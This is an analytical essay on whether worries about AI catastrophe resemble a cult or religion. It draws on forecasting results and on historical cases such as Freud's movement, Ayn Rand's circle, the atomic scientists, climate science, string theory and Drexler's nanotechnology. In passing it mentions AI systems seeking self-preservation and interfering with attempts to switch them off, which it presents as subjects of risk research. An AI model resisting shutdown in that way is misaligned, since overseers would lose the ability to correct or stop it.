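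The eleven skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project could explain the case for worry, which is evidence against advocates' theory that skeptics don't understand it. When everyone was asked after the project for the best arguments on each side, the skeptics mentioned instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be reckless, much as the worriers did. The worriers could likewise explain why killing everyone is hard and why long theoretical arguments often fail. Some participants complained that the other side had still missed the point, and there may be a deeper kind of understanding than a good summary shows, but the skeptics' doubts can't be explained by their not having read the arguments.

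The two groups still started from different places, the skeptics from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and the worriers from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The worriers were also readier to trust an argument with many steps, which is the habit Pinker blames on the community. The project can't show whether they picked up that habit from their friends or already had it and chose their friends because of it.

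Both groups estimated that whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030 was among the most informative things they could learn. Rosenberg and colleagues think relying on peers in this way is probably sensible, because when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. It also means that a group can keep the same view for years because everyone in it is waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

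Such stubbornness also occurs in disputes outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had worked with opponents on other disputes, about 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

Some people elsewhere know the arguments as well as the programmer who moved to Berkeley does, and still reject them. For her, this is more troubling than anything Pinker has said. It gives her a reason to be less sure of her belief, however she came by it. The skeptics have the same reason to be less sure of their 0.12% estimate.

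### Whose forecasts came true

If one group had clearly predicted the next few years better, we might trust it more about the rest of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. On three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had given the actual results two to three and a half times the probability the superforecasters had.

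Those four results all came out as they did because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so the experts deserve credit for only one good judgement. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the actual evidence is weaker.

The experts did worse in fields other than AI. Those in climate technology expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists seem to expect rapid progress in their own field, and in AI that expectation happened to be right. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that assumes current trends will continue.

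The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between how accurate people's forecasts had been and how worried they were about the long run. The most accurate quarter of forecasters didn't lean towards expecting catastrophe or away from it. An outsider therefore can't yet use track records to decide which side to trust, though the next batch of questions will have answers in 2030. Even correct forecasts about the speed of AI progress wouldn't settle much, because the skeptics in the follow-up already expected machines to surpass us and disagreed about what would happen next.

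### How far this amounts to a consensus

People often conflate the claim that AI carries a risk of catastrophe too large to ignore with the advocates' stronger claim that catastrophe is likely or close to likely. Miller's three conditions for a consensus based on knowledge give different results for the two claims.

The first claim has socially diverse support. Academics and company researchers accept it, as do people who studied in Asia, Europe and America, and most of them have little to gain from saying so. Even several of the skeptics in the follow-up accept it. Shared meaning is more of a problem, because the surveys counted permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe, while the follow-up counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. A future in which AI rules over a billion comfortable people would count only in the surveys, so some of the gap between 5% and 0.12% comes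 from the difference in questions.

The condition about evidence is the hardest to assess, because a survey percentage doesn't show why people answered as they did. The worried participants in the follow-up gave several reasons, such as the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment and competition between companies. Any of these could be wrong without the others being wrong, but the skeptics were right that little of the case then rested on anything a machine had done. An outsider can reasonably take the researchers' agreement as a sign that the danger deserves attention, but can learn very little from it about how large the danger is.

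The stronger claim has much less support of this kind. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, only about one researcher in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. Alexander's estimate is well above that of most researchers in the field, and Yudkowsky's is far higher than Alexander's.

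## Earlier movements that were called cults or religions

Other well-educated people were accused of belonging to a cult before AI risk advocates were. Since 1900, critics have said something similar about Freud's followers, Ayn Rand's admirers, the physicists who warned about the atomic bomb, climate scientists, string theorists and the first enthusiasts for nanotechnology. Some of these people were right, some were wrong, and it is still unknown whether the string theorists are right. If groups that face this charge nearly always turned out to be wrong, outsiders would have a reason to distrust AI risk advocates without learning anything about AI.

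### Freud's followers

Psychoanalysis is both Sigmund Freud's theory that symptoms, dreams and slips of the tongue express repressed wishes, many of them sexual and dating from childhood, and the treatment he based on it. Ernest Jones, one of Freud's closest allies, describes its reception in *The Life and Work of Sigmund Freud* (1955). In 1910 the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche blamed the method on mystical tendencies in a paper called "A Psychical Epidemic among Doctors". Freud was amused, and told Carl Jung that the paper was "a magnificent advertisement". The same year a New York neurologist urged his colleagues to crush "Freudism" along with Christian Science.

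Some of these critics reasoned very badly. Jones reports that Theodor Ziehen, who directed the psychiatric clinic in Berlin, had a patient with an urge to lift women's skirts in the street. Ziehen asked whether the urge extended to older women, and the man said it extended even to his mother and sister. Ziehen then had the case recorded as "definitely non-sexual". Jones was not a neutral witness, but if his account is true, Ziehen's criticism had little to teach Freud.

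Freud's followers soon gave their critics stronger evidence. In 1912, after Alfred Adler had broken with Freud and while Jung was drifting away, Jones proposed a small "Old Guard" whose members would promise not to depart publicly from the basic tenets, such as repression and infantile sexuality, without first discussing their views with the others. Freud was delighted and insisted that the committee be strictly secret. The next year he gave each of the five members an antique engraved stone, which they had set in gold rings. *Le Comité secret des « paladins » de Freud* quotes a letter in which Jones passed on a colleague's wish that Freud analyse a few men who could then represent "the pure theory".

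Freud denied that he was intolerant. *Sigmund Freud*, an essay on his movement, quotes him arguing that an arrogant man who thought himself infallible could never have kept so many intelligent followers. But most of the intelligent people who disagreed with him had left, so the loyalty of the rest is weak evidence that he was tolerant. The committee produced little harmony. A review in The New York Review of Books describes ceaseless conflict among its members, and Jones says that two of the original five eventually broke their promise.

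Karl Popper made a more serious complaint than Hoche's, which was that Freud's and Adler's theories could each explain opposite behaviors equally well. Popper (1962), in *Popper’s Account of Scientific Theories*, recalls describing a child's case to Adler in 1919. Adler immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that it had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold. He noticed that either theory could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it as easily as a man who dies trying to save the child. Albert Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend by a definite amount, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington's observations of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that it didn't.

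Popper also noticed that Freud's admirers attributed people's doubts about the theory to repressions that nobody had yet analysed. This is a clear case of what Begby calls evidential preemption, because an objection to the theory becomes a symptom that the theory predicts.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought Popper was too lenient on Freud. Unlike Popper, he argued that psychoanalysis was testable. For example, Freud traced paranoia to repressed homosexuality, so paranoia ought to become rarer where people stop condemning homosexuality. Grünbaum also argued that the evidence for psychoanalysis was poor, because patients tend to produce the memories their analysts expect. The anthropologist Ernest Gellner asked why such a theory had been so successful. Álvarez, in *The Psychoanalytic Movement*, summarises one half of Gellner's 1985 book as the claim that the system is untestable and unsubstantiated.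 Auerbach, in *Ernest Gellner and The Psychoanalytic Movement*, prefers the other half, in which Gellner compares analysts to a guild with initiation rites. Gellner thought analysts offered lonely modern people a ritual and a close personal relationship in the language of medicine, which people would want whether or not the theory was true.

Later evidence supports the treatment more than the theory. *The efficacy of psychodynamic psychotherapy for young adults* pooled 22 studies of therapies descended from Freud's. Patients did much better than people on a waiting list or in ordinary care, but not significantly better than people who received other therapies or drugs. Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues (2024), in *Psychotherapy Works*, report that established therapies in general work well for most common disorders, and that factors shared by the different schools may matter. A patient's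 recovery therefore doesn't confirm the Oedipus complex, since a therapist who rejects the idea might have helped as much. Psychologists now agree that much mental activity is unconscious, but Freud's more distinctive claims have little support. According to *Psychodynamic Therapies for the Treatment of Substance Addictions*, most psychodynamic theories of addiction lack solid evidence, and researchers in this tradition began rigorous testing only in the last few decades.

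### Ayn Rand's circle

The novelist Ayn Rand called her philosophy Objectivism. It holds that reason can discover objective truths, that people should pursue their own interests, and that unregulated capitalism is the best political system. Her circle in New York is an especially uncomfortable precedent for the Rationalists because its members also prided themselves on reason and independence. Yudkowsky's *Guardians of Ayn Rand* opens with a long quotation on how such a group can become a cult.

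Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist who had briefly belonged to Ayn Rand's circle, called it a cult in the Mises Institute's *The Sociology of the Ayn Rand Cult* (1972). He says that members were not allowed to read her opponents, that a small difference in wording could get them into trouble, and that therapists trained in her philosophy searched their patients for hidden disagreements with it. The leaders put members on trial and had the accused person's closest friend write the letter of expulsion. One senior member doubted a basic tenet, which Rothbard thought was that the member himself existed. The member was sure that Rand had an answer but was afraid to ask for it, so he waited for years, hoping somebody else would ask and be expelled.

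The worst episode came in 1968, when Rand broke with her deputy, Nathaniel Branden. The two had been having an affair, and she had discovered that he was also seeing another woman. Her followers didn't know about her affair with Branden, but they had to declare that she was right. Rothbard says that a person could be expelled just for asking for the facts.

Rand's defenders have long replied that Rothbard invented these stories because her circle had accused him of plagiarism. Flynn (2025), in *Murray Rothbard's Lost Letters on Ayn Rand*, reports on correspondence found in a Pennsylvania warehouse in 2022. In December 1957, months before anyone accused him, Rothbard described a humourless group whose members thought it evil to deny that Rand was the greatest mind since at least Aristotle. So he didn't make up the charge in revenge. But he took back his criticisms a few weeks later, and his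 account of one expulsion changed. He wrote in the letter that a young man had offended by ranking the economist Ludwig von Mises above Rand, but in 1989 he said the young man had named a friend as the most important intellectual influence on his life.

Michael Shermer, on whose podcast Pinker made his case in November 2026, had reached a similar verdict on Rand's circle in 1993. His Skeptic article *The Unlikeliest Cult in History* lists nine marks of a cult, including a leader who cannot be wrong and a belief in absolute truth. He thinks the group went wrong by believing that reason gives final answers, which implies that anyone who still disagrees after hearing the proof must be defective. Rand denied that her following was a cult. Branden partly agreed with her, but admitted that there was "a cultish aspect to our world".

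Later Objectivists have been less forthcoming. Biddle (2013), in *Is Objectivism a Cult?*, calls the comparison absurd. *Objectivism* checks only the majority of present-day Objectivists against two published lists of cult features, and allows that earlier periods might score differently. That restriction is sensible because a group can change, though this one changed slowly. A blogger at Econlib (2010) attended the official summer seminar in 1989, the year the movement expelled the philosopher David Kelley, and says it matched what biographers describe. Raritan Quarterly's *In the Rand Archive* (2017) reports that the Ayn Rand Institute later opened up to outside scholars, apparently because it realised that its defensiveness made Objectivism look like a cult.

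It is hard to say whether Rand was right, because most of her claims are about how people ought to live. The philosopher Michael Huemer notes in Cato Unbound's *Why Ayn Rand?* (2010) that Objectivists find her main argument for egoism completely convincing, while hardly anyone else finds it even slightly plausible. People often accept parts of a philosophy and reject the rest, so when an argument appeals only to people who accept nearly everything else its author says, its appeal probably comes from the author's influence. By contrast, many people accept only part of the argument about AI, including experts in Field's survey who expected machines to seek self-preservation but barely knew the advocates' jargon.

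Some of Rand's claims were about matters of fact. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *The Ridiculous Rise of Ayn Rand* (2012) says that Rand thought altruism was impossible, and points out that this is an empirical question. In experiments from the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Batson found that people who felt sympathy for a stranger receiving electric shocks often offered to take her place, even when they could leave. Rothbard also reports that Rand's circle treated smoking as a moral obligation, because a character in *Atlas Shrugged* compares a lit cigarette to a fire in the mind. The US Surgeon General announced in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and Rand had surgery for the disease in 1974.

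Shermer, however, accepts most of Ayn Rand's philosophy. He has read *Atlas Shrugged* at least three times and says that she probably influenced him more than any other author. He thinks her ideas should be judged on the evidence for them, just as the validity of Isaac Newton's physics doesn't depend on his unpleasant character.

### The frightened physicists

Nobody seriously called the atomic scientists a cult, but critics did attribute their warnings to their state of mind. After Hiroshima, many people who had worked on the bomb campaigned for civilian and international control of atomic energy. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey published "I'm a Frightened Man" in the magazine *Collier's*, telling readers that he was writing to frighten them too. Opponents mocked the campaigners as a "league of frightened men", after the title of a popular detective novel, and said that skill in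 physics did not qualify them to give political advice.

The campaigners did have something like a creed. In November 1946 a committee headed by Einstein issued six statements that it said all scientists accepted. It said that the bomb would become cheap, plentiful and more destructive, that no defence against it existed or was likely to, and that other nations would discover the secret for themselves. It also said that preparing for atomic war was futile and would ruin society, that a new war would be fought with atomic bombs, which would surely destroy civilisation, and that the only solution was international control and, in the end, the abolition of war.

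The scientists' technical statements have held up well. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build its own bomb. Many of the scientists expected it to take about five, and the first Soviet test came in August 1949. Spying probably saved the Soviets only a year or two. The United States also never found a reliable defence against a large missile attack.

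The political statements have held up less well. The superpowers prepared for atomic war for more than forty years without ruining American society, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nothing like the control that Einstein's committee wanted was ever established. The Cuban missile crisis suggests that this may have been luck. The same people signed all six statements with equal confidence, though they knew far more about nuclear physics than about politics.

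### Environmentalism as a religion

*Remarks to the Commonwealth Club* (Crichton, 2003) is the best-known version of the charge against people who warn about the climate. Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*, called environmentalism "the religion of choice for urban atheists". In his account, unspoiled nature is Eden, pollution is the fall, a day of judgement is coming, sustainability is salvation, and organic food is the communion wafer. He also listed failed predictions, including the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation in America, and compared environmentalists to a man with a placard who keeps changing the date of the end of the world.

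The New Atlantis describes the speech as widely quoted, and one admirer sent the full text to the US government as a comment on its rules for peer review. But History News Network's *Michael Crichton, a Second-Rate Michael Moore?* (2003) complains that Crichton told environmentalists to be scientific and didn't follow his own advice.

Crichton was right about Ehrlich, and right that birth rates were falling almost everywhere. But he also presented several false claims as facts. He said second-hand smoke harms nobody, but the Surgeon General concluded in 2006 that it causes heart disease and lung cancer. He said DDT had not killed birds, although biologists had shown that it thinned the eggshells of falcons and eagles. He said Antarctica was gaining ice, but a large international comparison of satellite data later found that it had lost more than two trillion tonnes between 1992 and 2017.

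Researchers have since tested how far climate scientists agree. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes read 928 abstracts on climate change and found none that rejected the view that humans are causing it. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues sorted almost 12,000 abstracts by whether they endorsed that view. About two-thirds took no position, and 97% of the rest endorsed it. The economist Richard Tol criticized Cook's methods but agreed that the literature overwhelmingly supports the conclusion that humans are causing climate change.

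Temperature records are better evidence against Crichton's claim than these studies are, because members of a church would also show 97% agreement. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 published projections, the oldest from 1970, with the warming that followed. Ten were about right. The number rose to 14 when the researchers corrected for actual emissions of carbon dioxide and other pollutants, which a climate model can't be expected to predict.

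The physicist Richard Muller distrusted the existing temperature records and built a new one, partly with money from a foundation run by Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who opposed climate regulation. By 2012 Muller had concluded that the warming was real and that humans were causing almost all of it. His conclusion, like Hinton's warning about AI, is stronger evidence because few people would have predicted it.

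Some environmentalists may well hold their beliefs as Crichton described, with guilt, rituals and no interest in evidence. They still happen to be right about warming, which other people have established by measurement.

### String theorists

String theory is an attempt to combine gravity with quantum mechanics by describing particles as tiny vibrating strings. The strings would be so small that observing them directly might take a collider about a million billion times as powerful as the largest existing one. In 2006 the physicist Lee Smolin, in *The Trouble with Physics*, and the mathematician Peter Woit, in *Not Even Wrong*, argued that the theory dominated its field without having made a testable prediction.

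Smolin borrowed the term "groupthink" from the psychologist Irving Janis, who used it for groups whose wish for agreement overrides their judgement. He said that string theorists were hugely self-confident, identified with their group almost as believers do with a religion, ignored outsiders and thought their results stronger than they were. For example, many string theorists repeated the claim that somebody had proved that calculations in the theory never give infinite answers, but few had checked it. When Smolin followed the citations, he found proofs that covered only the first steps of the calculation.

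The string theorist Joseph Polchinski replied in a review of both books that physicists had taken up string theory because of its results. In 1996, for example, Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa had used it to count the possible internal states of certain black holes and got the number that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived in a different way. Polchinski thought the physics explained the theory's popularity well enough without Smolin's sociology. Smolin, a founder of a rival theory, also had a stake in the dispute.

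Twenty years later the quarrel is still unresolved. Many physicists had hoped that the Large Hadron Collider would produce the partner particles that string theory seems to require. None have been found, but the theory never required them to appear at the collider's energies. Mathematicians have found string theory very useful, but that doesn't settle whether the world is made of strings.

### Drexler's assemblers

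In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted that people would one day build "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could put almost anything together atom by atom. They could cure diseases and make goods nearly free, but if they copied themselves without limit, they could also turn the living world into what he called "grey goo". Drexler helped found the Foresight Institute in California to prepare for these machines, and it attracted many of the people who later worried about AI. Yudkowsky's early expectation that nanotechnology would soon wipe out humanity came from Drexler's ideas.

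In a 1996 *Scientific American* article, Gary Stix compared the nanotechnology movement to a cargo cult. The physicist Richard Feynman had used that phrase for work that looks like science but never produces anything. He was alluding to Pacific islanders who were said to have built imitation airstrips and waited for planes to land. In a long rebuttal, the Foresight Institute pointed out that Feynman himself had suggested in 1959 that people might arrange atoms one by one.

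Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, objected in 2001 that an assembler would have to hold many atoms in place at once to control a chemical reaction. He argued that its fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and that ribosomes in every living cell already build proteins to order. Smalley replied that the machinery of cells works in water and can't make steel or silicon chips, so Drexler had to say what liquid his machines would use or how they would work without one. In their last exchange, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003, Smalley wrote that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children".

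In 2006, a panel of the US National Research Council found that nobody could reliably predict what such machines would be able to do, and it asked for experiments. Chemists have since built simple molecular machines and folded DNA into intricate shapes, but forty years after Drexler's book there is still no assembler. Drexler argued in 2004 that useful nanotechnology wouldn't need machines that copy themselves in the wild, which makes grey goo much less likely. Nobody has proved that assemblers are impossible, but the people who expected them by 2010 were wrong.

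### Heaven in a machine

Critics had called belief in superhuman machines religious long before ChatGPT. In his 2000 essay "One Half a Mani­festo", the computer scientist Jaron Lanier described a dogma of interlocking beliefs that he called cybernetic totalism. Its adherents think that people are only patterns of information, that Darwin's theory explains all creativity, and that computers will become the masters of matter and life within our lifetimes. Lanier saw this last belief as an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, and thought the dogma might spread as widely as Freud's or Marx's ideas had.

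Lanier also argued that no amount of hardware would produce a godlike machine, because programs kept getting bigger, slower and more brittle even as computer chips got faster every year. That looked reasonable when people wrote programs line by line. It looks weaker now that the most capable systems learn from examples and improve when companies give them more computing power. His complaint about dogma doesn't depend on this argument, but the argument, unlike the complaint, gave readers a reason to think the believers were wrong.

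Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison in more detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He spent time among roboticists and read the popular books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to copy their minds into computers. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses describe people who feel alienated from a corrupt world and expect God to replace it with a perfect one, where they will live in new, purified bodies. Geraci argued that Moravec and Kurzweil tell a similar story, except that evolution takes God's place. He also thought such stories helped win prestige and money for research.

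Geraci's pattern fits the hopes for AI better than the fears. In the most common account of AI catastrophe, everyone dies, including believers, and no one gets a new body. But some advocates expect something like paradise if engineers solve the alignment problem in time.

The usual reply is that a true story can resemble a religious one. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. Several physicists, including Fred Hoyle, who named the theory the "big bang", disliked it partly because it sounded like Genesis. Most physicists came to accept it after astronomers reported in 1965 that they had found faint radiation left over from the early universe. A critic who had rejected the theory because a priest proposed it and it resembled Genesis would have been wrong.

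Such religious parallels are also too easy to find. Dental advice can be made to look like a religion by treating healthy teeth as a lost golden age, sugar as the fall, toothache as the day of reckoning, flossing as salvation and twice-yearly checkups as confession. Any warning about harm that people bring on themselves can be made to fit this pattern, so the fit is almost no evidence of whether the harm is real.

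The resemblance is still somewhat relevant. If people find stories about judgement and rescue unusually easy to believe, they will accept more of them on poor evidence, so the number of people who believe such a story is weaker evidence that it's true.

### Whether the charge predicted error

| Group | Charge | Features present | What became of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freud's followers | Mental epidemic, guild, false science | Secret committee; doubt treated as a symptom | Treatment helps; most distinctive theories lack support |
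| Rand's circle | Cult | Revered leader; policed reading; trials and expulsions | Main ethical argument persuades few outsiders; wrong about smoking |
| Atomic scientists | Frightened and naive | Shared list of statements; deliberate appeals to fear | Right about the weapon; mostly wrong or unproved about politics |
| Climate scientists | Religion | Near-unanimity; activists who talk of guilt and doom | Right about warming |
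| String theorists | Groupthink | Great confidence; claims repeated without checking | Undecided |
| Drexler's supporters | Cargo cult | Founding text; institute; story of doom | No assembler after forty years |

On a generous count, two of the six groups were right about their main claim, three were wrong or have little to show for it, and the sixth group's claim is not yet settled. This doesn't show that a group accused of being a cult has about a one-in-three chance of being right, because the count depends on which groups someone chose to look at. If two groups of scientists whom critics unfairly mocked replaced Rand's circle and Drexler's supporters, the accusation would seem to be a sign that a group is right.

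Being called a cult is evidence against a group only if critics make the charge more often against wrong groups than right ones. Suppose a thousand groups have alarming or eccentric theories, and a hundred of the groups are right. If critics call 30% of the right groups and 60% of the wrong ones cults, they will accuse 570 groups, of which 30, or about 5%, are right. An outsider who hears the charge should then lower the chance that a group is right from 10% to about 5%. If someone picked three right groups and three wrong ones from the 570 as examples, half would be right no matter how often critics accused each kind.

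Nobody has compiled such a list, and it would be hard to do. Historians remember the atomic scientists because the bomb was real, but have forgotten hundreds of groups whose members were wrong and whose critics wrote nothing down. The earlier groups also aren't independent of the people they are compared with, since Yudkowsky borrowed from Drexler and took Rand's circle as a warning.

### Measurement and dissent inside the field

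Among critics of the six groups, Crichton and the opponents of the atomic scientists objected mostly to the tone and narrative structure of the warnings, while Rothbard and Popper described what happened to people who disagreed. The second kind of criticism proved more reliable, at least in these cases. A frightened physicist can still measure accurately, but a group that expels doubters or treats their doubt as a symptom loses a way of finding its mistakes.

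The groups that proved right also worked on questions where evidence could prove them wrong, and capable critics could examine the same data. Muller could average thermometer readings without permission from climate scientists. The evidence for psychoanalysis came mainly from private conversations between patients and analysts who already believed the theory, and anyone who wanted to see it firsthand usually had to be trained by believers. In Rand's circle, outside knowledge tended to make people leave. Rothbard says that young members who studied history or another subject often discovered that Rand was wrong about it, and then began to question her other views.

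Even this finding is partly a selection effect. A theory that nobody can test by measurement can't be proved right, so every group that was proved right had some contact with measurement. String theorists may be right even though what they study is too small to measure. Being able to measure also isn't enough if nobody makes the right measurement. Doctors blamed acid for ulcers for thirty years, and at any time in those years they could have looked harder for bacteria in their patients' stomachs.

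AI risk advocates have critics inside the field, some as distinguished as LeCun, whom nobody can expel from computer science. Researchers can also measure what present systems do, such as whether a model interferes with attempts to switch it off. But the advocates' central claim, much like Drexler's in 1986, is about a device that nobody has built. Drexler could wait for the experiment without much risk, but the advocates don't think they can, so they want society to act on less evidence than physicists or chemists would normally accept.
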